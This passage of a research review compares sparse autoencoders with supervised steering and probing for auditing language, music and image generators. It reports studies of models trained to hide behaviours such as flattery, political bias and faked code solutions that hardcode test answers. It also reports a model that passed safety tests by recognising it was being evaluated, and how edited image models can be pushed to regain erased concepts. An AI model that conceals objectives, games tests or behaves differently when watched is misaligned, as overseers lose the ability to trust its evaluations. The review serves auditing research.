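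The 70% is consistent with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. They compared two dictionaries of 131,000 entries, most of which are presumably rare features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg started from only 4,096 entries, which should be the common ones, and looked for each of them in dictionaries up to 32 times as large. They also required only the decoder directions to match. We would expect both results if SAEs find common features reliably but which rare features they find is somewhat arbitrary.

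The theory gives only weak guarantees for rare features. If the frequency of the $i$th atom falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms that the principle guarantees grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that, and the researchers think the bound can be improved. But the principle guarantees a feature that is active in one conversation in a million only if everything left out of the dictionary has a lower total frequency than that.

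The guarantee is also weaker for hierarchies. It covers when a feature is active but not its exact direction. In the earlier example with "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), one can also write a dog's activation as

$$(1, 1) = 1.5\,(1, 0) + 1\,(-0.5, 1)$$

The second entry is still active for dogs and only for dogs, so it would pass any test of its label. But steering along (−0.5, 1) would add "dog" and remove some "animal".

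The theory also assumes that all features are directions, which the weekday circle and other counterexamples seem to contradict. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reply that a few ordinary features with correlated strengths can produce curved shapes, and show small sets of features that trace dates and colours. Their explanation makes the curves consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that the network treats those features as separate.

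Both networks in the tests were embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search and do not generate anything. This is the biggest gap for an audit of generative models. A language model has an activation for every token at every layer, and each has to carry information for predicting what comes next. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest these activations as a natural next place to test the theory.

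## Which approach finds more in language models?

Methods that learn from labelled examples have mostly beaten sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when researchers supply the concept. Neither approach has a clear lead when an auditor has to find a hidden behaviour that nobody has named, and some of the best results there have come from tools that don't use the model's internals.

### Detecting a given concept

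Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and trained five kinds of classifier, including an ordinary linear probe, on the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they converted the same activation into feature strengths, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on those.

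With enough SAEs to choose from, one will beat the ordinary probes on any given test by luck. The researchers therefore simulated someone who picks the method with the best validation score for each task and only then looks at the test score, and they compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this person picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

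Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe that uses a handful of meaningful features should overfit less than one that uses thousands of raw coordinates. On average, SAEs didn't help in these cases either. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, such as sentences in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes.

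The labels did help somewhat in diagnosing a probe. One task was to spot the phrase "living room", and the eight features that best separated the classes included one whose label was about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024. An ordinary probe has no labelled parts to inspect and remove in this way.

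Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results to the information lost when an SAE reconstructs an activation. This loss can't be the full explanation, because a representation with less information can still make a concept easier for a linear classifier to detect, as the later layers of an image classifier do. But SAEs evidently don't make these 113 concepts much easier to detect.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognise words. For steering, another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic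 mean of the three, so a fluent response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (an axis trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
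| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Every concept on the list was originally the automatic label of an SAE feature, which should have favoured the SAEs, but the feature with that label detected the concept poorly. Using the training examples to choose a feature instead raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the failure therefore came from the labels, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labelling is at least partly to blame. An auditor who searches a dictionary by label would have the same problem.

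Word counts alone reach a detection score of 0.914 without using anything from inside the network, so a method can do well here just by recognising vocabulary. The difference of means scores only slightly higher.

### Steering towards a given concept

SAE steering has improved since AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One feature in an early layer of Gemma was active on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer promoted the word "hair", although its strongest activations weren't on that word. Steering with it produced sensible sentences about hair.

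Researchers can find features that affect a model's output by strengthening each feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, then checking whether the words that the feature's direction should promote become more likely. This takes one run per feature and no labelled examples. With the features that did badly on this check removed, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another. In AxBench, SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140 at those layers, and prompting scored about 1.07 at both.

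The filter explains only part of the improvement. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it, so something else in their set-up must have helped. And since each AxBench concept comes with one SAE feature, dropping a feature seems to drop its concept from the average too, whereas the prompting scores cover all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches and steered with those. On several forums, the scores were close to those AxBench had reported for LoRA, though still below prompting. But they had selected tags for which the SAE had a good feature, so the results show that some SAE features are good controls but not whether an SAE will have one for the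 concept an auditor needs.

Supervised steering has also improved. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions both to add and to suppress a concept, which substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes interventions trained to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to a model's activations, with a separate strength for each token. On three character traits, including sycophancy, the best version scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 in three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting at the same level of coherence. This version acts on every layer at once, so it is no longer a single axis, but someone must still name the trait and supply examples.

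All these tests are limited in what they can establish because, as Wu and colleagues note, supervised methods only work for concepts known in advance. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind came to the same view after spending most of 2024 on SAEs. The team found SAEs good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than probes and steering vectors for concepts it could already name.

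### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Researchers can test discovery by training a model to behave in an unusual way and asking auditors who don't know the behaviour to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues had four teams of human auditors look for a model's hidden objective. The objective was related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model, and the model had been trained further to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective.

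That result is encouraging, but it can't show which approach was responsible. The techniques in such audits include SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, and four teams are too few to separate their effects. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model and built many more targets. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught each behaviour to Llama 3.3 70B twice, once with conversations that demonstrate it and once with documents that describe it. They then trained two versions of each resulting model not to confess, one with a milder method and one with a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

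The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Three black-box tools, each with a helper model that generates varied inputs | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
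| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records of conversations from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering along an honesty axis | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. Taken together, the five white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On the equivalent models trained on demonstrations, it rose from 33.5% to 34.4%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them.

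An SAE can still help a lot in a particular case. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, the models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

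### What the success rates measure

A success rate in AuditBench measures the combined performance of a tool, a scaffold and an investigator. The scaffold is the software that controls what the tool does and what the investigator sees. The helper model affected success even though the techniques were the same with and without it. One technique raised success to 58.0% with the helper, but without the helper, the investigator never used that technique in two thirds of the runs.

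The SAE result depends on the scaffold too. The tool recorded activations on 50 general-purpose questions, listed the 50 strongest features at each token and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of a particular law, general questions may never activate the relevant features. The strongest features also may not be the ones that distinguish the altered model from the original. AuditBench is therefore better evidence against this way of using an SAE than against the SAE's dictionary.

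Sometimes the investigator didn't use the evidence it had. On the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE produced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed that the model was writing the expected test answers into its programs. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same features. Tools could also waste the investigator's time. With the records from the automated audit, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and it often pursued suspicions taken from those records.

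Allowing ten guesses also makes the percentages look better than they would in practice. A successful run can include nine wrong guesses, which a real auditor would have to rule out. Because every target has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would make an ordinary model look suspicious.

### Two axes called honesty

AuditBench computed its honesty axis as the difference between last-token activations for honest and dishonest responses. The tool added this axis at layer 40 and showed the investigator the steered answer beside the normal one. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads, which helps explain why the success rate fell to 22.3%.

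Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator another honesty axis, the one they built from scenarios in which a model is asked about a mistake it made. It acts at layer 26 and uses the average over a whole response. Their steering methods do not change a token that is already on the honest side. They tested it on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and the investigator now succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs.

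The 22.3% figure is an average over all 56 models, so it can't fairly be compared with this result. On the same two groups, the original honesty tool succeeded 35% to 39% of the time and the investigator without steering 42% to 44%, so the new axis roughly doubled the success rate. It also did about as well as the best black-box tool, which had reached 86.6% and 82.6% on those groups. There is no such result for the models trained on demonstrations, which were harder to audit.

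Both axes have the same name, but they come from different examples, layers and positions in the text, and the tools apply them differently. Herbster and colleagues credit both their examples and their steering methods for the improvement. One could separate the two effects by applying the old axis with the new method and the new axis with the old method.

The new axis may also measure something narrower than honesty, because in the scenarios used to build it the model always has a mistake to admit, so every honest response is also a confession. Suppose a layer has two numbers, (truthful, confessing). Honest responses are then at (1, 1) and dishonest ones at (0, 0), and the difference is (1, 1), which steers the model towards confession as much as towards truth. Adding equally many scenarios in which the model has done nothing wrong would separate the two. In those, an honest denial is at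 (1, 0) and a false confession at (0, 1). The average honest response is then at (1, 0.5) and the average dishonest one at (0, 0.5), and their difference is (1, 0).

Every model in AuditBench has something to confess, so an axis for confession would be nearly as useful there as one for honesty. Results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the new axis isn't only about confession. Steering along it raised the model's honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. I would still want to test the axis on a model with nothing to hide before relying on it in a real audit.

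### Implanted and natural behaviours

How a model was trained strongly affected how easy it was to audit. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing it, but 22.2% on models that had learned it from demonstrations and were trained more strongly against confessing. On the second group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

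The documents probably explain much of the difference. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour has learned to produce descriptions of that behaviour, and a tool can succeed by getting it to repeat one. A model may not have learned to describe a flaw that emerges by accident during ordinary training.

Narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that it modifies a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. That would help any method that looks for anomalies, whereas a natural flaw might be spread across many features that also serve useful purposes. On the other hand, an investigator gets no credit for reporting a real quirk that the base model already had. We don't know which of the four groups most resembles a future model with a dangerous flaw, so we have little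 reason to trust a tool that works on only one of them.

### Comparing a model with its peers

An SAE trained on a single model has no way to tell ordinary features from strange ones. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, therefore compare a new model with several others. They train one dictionary on the activations of four models reading the same text, which they call an atlas. For a new model with activation $h$, they fit a linear map $D$ that predicts $h$ from the atlas's feature strengths $z$. What remains is

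$$r = h - Dz$$

and they train a second SAE on $r$ alone. The residual, which a list of named axes simply leaves over, becomes the place to search.

One test of the residual SAE used Mistral and Qwen models that had been given hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. A feature for the objective ranked first in the residual SAE in all six runs. On the Mistral models, the best matching feature ranked 12th in an SAE trained on the whole activation and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on a pair of models. Neither comparison was run on Qwen. Suppressing the top six directions reduced expression of the objectives from 100% to 0% without affecting responses to unrelated prompts.

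But Wu and Che had to know the planted objective to rank the features. They ranked them by how much more active each was on texts that showed the objective than on texts that didn't. The result shows that the residual SAE isolates the objective well. An auditor who doesn't know which texts to contrast would still have to find the relevant feature among thousands.

Much of the residual reflects the limits of the atlas rather than anything peculiar to the new model. An atlas built without Qwen left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, and an atlas built from four models including Qwen still left 53% unexplained. A flaw shared by all four models would also become part of the atlas, so it might never appear in the residual.

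In a test with no planted objective, Wu and Che ranked Qwen's residual features by how much more active they were on political text. They found a group related to emergency powers, media suspensions and arguments for putting law and order above individual rights. On prompts chosen to show a law-and-order framing, suppressing these features reduced the share of answers with that framing from 100% to 42%. The researchers had chosen to look at politics but had not specified this framing in advance.

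Other searches work in a similar way. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system with two parts. One part finds SAE features that distinguish texts on a given topic from other texts. The user has to supply the topic but doesn't have to know which features to look for. The other part tests and revises the label of a given feature. It changed one label from expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting to informal French in that context.

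### Could a named axis have found it?

Two cases from 2025 involve problems that nobody had planted for an auditor to find. In one, according to Nanda, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect result on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but only because it had recognised that it was being tested. The researchers computed a vector from the difference in activations between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user. Steering with this vector seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could try to measure its behaviour again.

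By this account, the decisive tool was the simplest kind of named axis. Nanda uses the case to argue for methods that take little effort and have a clear purpose over attempts to understand a whole network. Someone had to suspect that the model could recognise tests, but earlier models had already done so less well, so an auditor in 2025 could reasonably have had "this is a test" on a list of concepts to check.

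Such an axis still needs the usual comparison with steering in random directions. Without it, bad behaviour after steering might come from the intervention itself and not reflect what the model would do with real users.

The other case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers investigated this with an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o. They looked for features that could steer the original model towards misalignment, and the most effective was number 10. In the base model's training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responded strongly to attempts to give the assistant a different persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona"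 feature.

The unlabelled features suggest that training on insecure code strengthens a representation of a kind of character, which would explain why the bad behaviour spreads to subjects unrelated to code. An auditor who started from the training data would more naturally have built an axis for insecure code. That axis might have detected insecure code well without showing why the model had changed on other subjects.

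A named axis could still have detected and partly corrected the problem. Herbster and colleagues trained a Llama model on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment, then steered it with the honesty axis they had built from the original model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. An auditor with that axis would have learned that dishonesty was part of the problem. But about half of the misaligned answers remained, and the auditor would have had no reason from the axis to look for a villainous character. An axis for "villain" might have worked better, but someone would have had to think of building it.

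Human expectations also influence the search for persona features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a follow-up comparison of feature activations, designed to cancel out changes due only to the subject of the training data. For each subject, the researchers took the 200 features whose activations rose most and the 200 whose activations fell most. They then chose among these by hand, favoring features whose descriptions mentioned things like harmful content, deception, sarcasm or refusal. The algorithm could find a feature that nobody had thought of, but the researchers would have been unlikely to choose it if its label sounded innocent, even if it contributed to the misalignment.

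## What have audits of image and music generators found?

Discovered features are harder to name in music than in text. A token of text is often a word, so the tokens that activate a feature suggest a label. The MusicGen family of models generates music one token at a time, and each token covers about 20 milliseconds of sound, which is too short for a listener to recognise anything. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) therefore interprets MusicGen's features from whole clips.

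### Named and unnamed features in MusicGen

The researchers ran about 160,000 clips of existing music, most of them about 10 seconds long, through a small and a large version of MusicGen and trained SAEs on five layers of each. They kept a feature only if it was active in 1% to 25% of the validation clips. This left 4,697 features across all layers and settings, half of them from a single SAE on an early layer of the large model.

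Each feature was labelled in two ways, using the ten clips that activated it most. Gemini, a Google model that accepts audio, wrote a free-form description of what the clips had in common. Classifiers from Essentia, an audio analysis library, assigned tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. CLAP, a model that compares sounds with text, scored how well each label fitted the clips.

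Eighty people then checked the labels for 400 features per method. For each feature, they listened to three clips, chose the best of several candidate labels and rated their confidence in it out of 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's descriptions. The more convincing labels therefore came from lists that people had written, even though an algorithm had found the features. However, a broad tag such as "rock" is easier to agree with than a detailed description. The ratings also don't measure whether a label predicts when its feature will be active, as the detection tests for language models do.

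Some features matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord, rock guitar solos and hardstyle (a kind of techno). Others were recognisable but had no established name. One was active on assorted electronic beeps, another on single sustained notes on any instrument, and another on wavering bell-like sounds. A fourth was active on romantic pop piano with the rigid timing and even loudness of a computer-played score.

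A long enough list of genres and instruments would have covered the familiar categories. The computer-played ballads would probably have scored high on axes for "piano" and "pop", but an auditor would have had no reason to suspect that the model distinguishes them from other pop piano. The evidence for such features is a handful of examples that the researchers labelled by hand, and we don't know how common the features are. Singh and colleagues suggest using CLAP scores to filter out poor labels, but this could remove the most novel features, since a sound without an established name is hard to match with a text.

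This method would also miss concepts that a named axis could find. The 25% limit excludes features active in a large share of music, which might include those for a steady beat or singing, and the 1% limit excludes rare features. An auditor who wants to know whether MusicGen represents tempo should therefore test for it directly, as earlier probing studies did.

To test steering, the researchers gave the large model the prompt "Simple melody" and pushed its activations along one feature at a time. For 268 of 1,071 features (25%), the music became more similar to the clips that activate the feature. This is weak evidence by itself, because almost any change to the music would bring it closer to the clips for some features.

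A listening test gave better evidence for the best features. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and picked the clip in each set that matched the target. They chose the steered clip 66 times out of 100, the unsteered clip 17 times, and a clip steered in a random direction 17 times. The test used only features from the 50 that had steered best, so it shows that some discovered features control the music, but not that a typical one does.

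### Pitch, loudness and timbre

An audit can use an SAE without discovering any concepts. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied audio autoencoders, which compress sound into the lists of numbers that many music generators work with. They trained SAEs on these lists, then trained linear probes to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE features. They measured timbre by how much of the sound's energy lies at high frequencies, a rough proxy.

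The probes classified pitch into 66 values, and loudness and timbre into 20 levels each. Their accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch, 17% to 63% for loudness and 17% to 46% for timbre, depending on the autoencoder and the SAE. Adding a probe's weights to the SAE features changed the corresponding property in example recordings and left the others largely intact.

People chose all three properties, so the results are about named concepts even though the probes read them from discovered features. The probes provide no information about rhythm, harmony or instruments, which were not on the list. Paek and colleagues didn't compare their probes with probes on the original numbers, so we can't tell whether the SAE made the properties easier to read.

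They then used the probes to follow DiffRhythm, a model that generates a song by gradually turning random noise into music. Over 32 steps, pitch settled first, around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness was still changing at the end. The researchers conclude that the model establishes pitch before it refines texture and dynamics. However, the probes' accuracy falls in roughly the same order, and a less accurate probe may give readings that take longer to settle. The probes were also trained on finished recordings and may be less accurate on unfinished ones.

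When people supply the concept, named axes and SAE features seem to control music about equally well. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on nine concepts, including piano, tempo and female vocals, in the music generator Ace-Step. They used prompts with and without each concept to compute its named axis, as a difference of means, and to choose its SAE features. Their main score measures how much of the concept a method adds for a given amount of change to the rest of the music.

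The SAE features scored 0.118 and the difference of means 0.104, each with an uncertainty of 0.019. In a listening study with 32 people, the difference of means scored slightly higher, 3.32 against 3.22 out of 5. The choice of layers mattered more than the choice of method. Restricting the difference of means to the two of 24 layers that most influenced these concepts raised its score from 0.075 to 0.104.

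In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) used musical knowledge without listing concepts. They studied models that analyse music rather than generate it, so their results may not carry over to generators. They shifted each recording up by one and two semitones and trained separate SAEs on the original and each shifted version, forcing all three to use the same entries at the same moment in the recording. An entry that represents a C major chord in one SAE should then represent C-sharp major in the SAE for the version one semitone higher.

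Lin and Xia matched similar directions across the SAEs to link each feature to its counterpart one semitone higher. Twelve semitones make an octave, so the features for a type of chord should form a ring of twelve. They found rings for major and minor chords, and once they had labelled one feature in a ring, they could work out the labels for the rest.

They also found a ring that nobody had reported before. In a piece in B-flat major, one of its features was active only when the chord was built on E-flat, the fourth note of the scale. In pieces in other major keys, a different feature in the ring was active for the chord on that key's fourth note. In minor keys, the ring tended to follow the major key that shares the same notes. An auditor would more naturally label each moment with the key itself. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the concept was familiar to experts but not an obvious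 one to test for.

### Features inside image generators

The main recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained some of the first SAEs on a diffusion model, SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step. They recorded what four of its blocks of layers added during generation for 1.5 million prompts. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features per block.

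Features in one block mostly affected the composition of the picture, those in another added local details, and those in a third changed colour, texture and style. The fourth block was harder to understand. Its features were active in consistent places, such as the lower right of faces, the neck or the left edge of the main object, but strengthening or removing them barely changed the picture.

The SAE revealed a concept, "left edge of the main object", that a list would probably have missed because hardly anyone would include it. But the weak effects of steering leave it unclear how the model uses this information. Automatic labelling with a vision-language model worked well only for the composition block, and the researchers found its descriptions for the other blocks unsatisfactory.

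To test the features' effects, they generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They then took the features that differed most between the two images and transferred them from one to the other. For eight of nine kinds of edit, this produced more of the intended change than transferring neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of overall change. The exception was deleting an object. In the researchers' example, the object often moved to another part of the picture, so someone who checked only the original spot would have counted the deletion as a success.

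An auditor can also search a dictionary of image features by name. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two newer generators and represented each feature by the image patches that activate it most. A separate model that compares images with text then finds the feature whose patches best match a query. The best match for "red dress" may be a feature for dresses of any colour, so the researchers subtract the representation of "dress" from the query to isolate the colour.

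Steering with a single feature found by text search achieved up to 86% of the improvement gained by steering with a direction computed from images with and without the desired change. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the best steering strength for each image afterwards.

A failed search is weak evidence that the generator lacks a concept. Xu and colleagues could search only for features that were active in at least 64 images. Some SAEs rebuilt activations well, but much of their dictionary was unused or had too few examples to search. The missing concept might be in one of those features, or in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture.

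### Concepts missing from generated images

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that generators produce too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large collection used to train many image generators, and gave the captions to four older models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They compared the generated images with the originals.

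For the comparison, they ran both sets of images through DINOv2, a vision model that doesn't generate anything, and used an SAE to break its activations into 32,000 features. Each direction in the SAE's dictionary had to be a weighted average of real data points, which makes the features more stable between training runs. If $\bar z_k$ is the average strength of feature $k$ over a set of images, the measure is

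$$\delta_k = \sigma\big(\bar z_k^{\text{generated}} - \bar z_k^{\text{real}}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ again squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both sets. The researchers call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

The thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. For example, a feature that averages 3 on real images and 0.5 on generated ones scores 0.08 and counts as suppressed. But strengths can't be negative, so a feature that averages 2 on real images can't count as suppressed even if it never appears in generated ones. The list of suppressed concepts can therefore leave out rare ones.

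Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. In all four models, the scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar problems, and their scores had a correlation of 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated much less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three models drew. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger differences.

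People had already noticed that image generators struggled with hands and with groups of four objects, so a list of known problems would have included both. White space on documents is a less obvious thing to check. With the SAE, researchers could find such gaps without first suspecting them.

All 32,000 features belong to DINOv2, however, and the researchers treated the generators as black boxes, so they audited only the outputs. If bird feeders are missing from the pictures, the generator may not represent them, it may represent them but fail to draw them, or the caption may not have mentioned them. Bohacek and colleagues found that vague captions caused some of the largest differences between individual images and their originals. To tell these cases apart, one could choose captions that mention a bird feeder and probe the generator's own activations for it.

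The audit will also miss any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly. A close match can be a bad sign, because some generated images with almost no difference from their originals turned out to be copies of templates that the model had memorised.

### Is an erased concept gone?

Developers sometimes edit an image generator so that it no longer produces a particular concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. This is called concept erasure. The usual test is to ask for the concept and check whether it appears. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the edited model's activations could bring the concept back.

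Researchers used six methods to try to erase each of 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old but much-studied image generator. The concepts were four kinds of object, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 11 left too few usable images for the test. The erasure had failed in about a fifth of all candidate images, where the concept still appeared.

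For the other 67 combinations, they used SAEs trained on the original model to find features whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit. They then pushed the edited model's activations along those features, without changing its weights or the prompt, and a classifier checked the images for the concept. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen features. They used the same prompts and starting noise each time, and tested on different scenes from those used to find the features. A concept counted as recovered if it appeared significantly more often than with the random features, by at least 20 percentage points.

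By this standard, they recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations with one rule for choosing layers and in 37 with another. At least one rule worked in 40 combinations, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. Some successes were only partial, such as cat fur without a cat. In 31 of the 40, the image also stayed close enough to the intended scene on an automatic measure.

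The figures are probably too high, because the researchers had already seen results on the test scenes when they made some of their choices, and they describe the main experiment as exploratory. When they fixed their procedure in advance and generated new images for cats and one erasure method, the classifier found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random features. The success rate for that combination in the main experiment was 76%. Human raters were more positive, judging that 10 of 20 sampled images for the same combination showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, against 1 of 20 for the control. In a small test on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, the difference was slight, at 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

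The researchers also tried directions built from named concepts, scaled to the same size. With the better of the two layer rules, the classifier found the concept in these shares of the images:

| Direction of the push | All concepts | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features weakened by the edit | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% |
| Difference of means | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% |
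| Classifier's axis | 5% | 7% | 8% | 1% |
| SAE features for a different concept | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Random SAE features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The SAE features were much better at recovering objects, but the difference of means was better at recovering styles. It recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the SAE features almost never did. An auditor using only the SAE features would have found no sign of Monet's style after any of the six edits. The choice of layers could matter just as much. For one erasure method, the SAE features recovered nothing under one layer rule and five concepts under the other. So when an auditor fails to recover a concept, other directions, layers or strengths might still recover it.

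A successful recovery doesn't prove that the concept was still in the edited model, either. The push came from the original model, so it carried information about the concept, and Shi and colleagues found that it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. A model that had lost its representation of cats but could still draw fur, ears and whiskers might combine them into a cat when pushed in the right direction. The ideal control would be a model trained without any images of cats, but a separately trained model would probably use different directions for everything, so the same push wouldn't correspond to cats in it.

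The result still matters for safety. If a small change to the activations brings back a forbidden concept, the edit offers little protection against someone who can make that change, wherever the information about the concept came from. To claim that the model no longer represents the concept, a developer needs other evidence, such as results from new probes trained on the edited model's activations.

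## Can named concepts and discovered features check each other?

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, SAE features were better at recovering erased objects, and the difference of means was better at recovering erased styles. An auditor with both kinds of direction can therefore use each to look for gaps in the other. If no combination of discovered features reproduces a named concept, the feature dictionary may be incomplete. A discovered feature that affects the output but matches no named concept may point to a concept missing from the auditor's list.

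### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose a way to measure the first kind of gap. They start from something that concept bottlenecks and SAEs have in common. A bottleneck gives each named concept a probability and an SAE gives each feature a strength, and neither number can be negative. Each method therefore has a set of directions $d_j$ that it can only add together, never subtract. The points one can reach in this way form a cone:

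$$\mathcal{C} = \Big\{\sum_j \alpha_j d_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

To grade an SAE, they take each named direction $v_i$ from a bottleneck and look for a few SAE directions that rebuild it. The weights are those that minimise

$$\Big\lVert v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_j \qquad (\alpha_j \ge 0)$$

where the second term favours using few directions. If $\hat v_i$ is the rebuilt version, the coverage score is

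$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert\hat v_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

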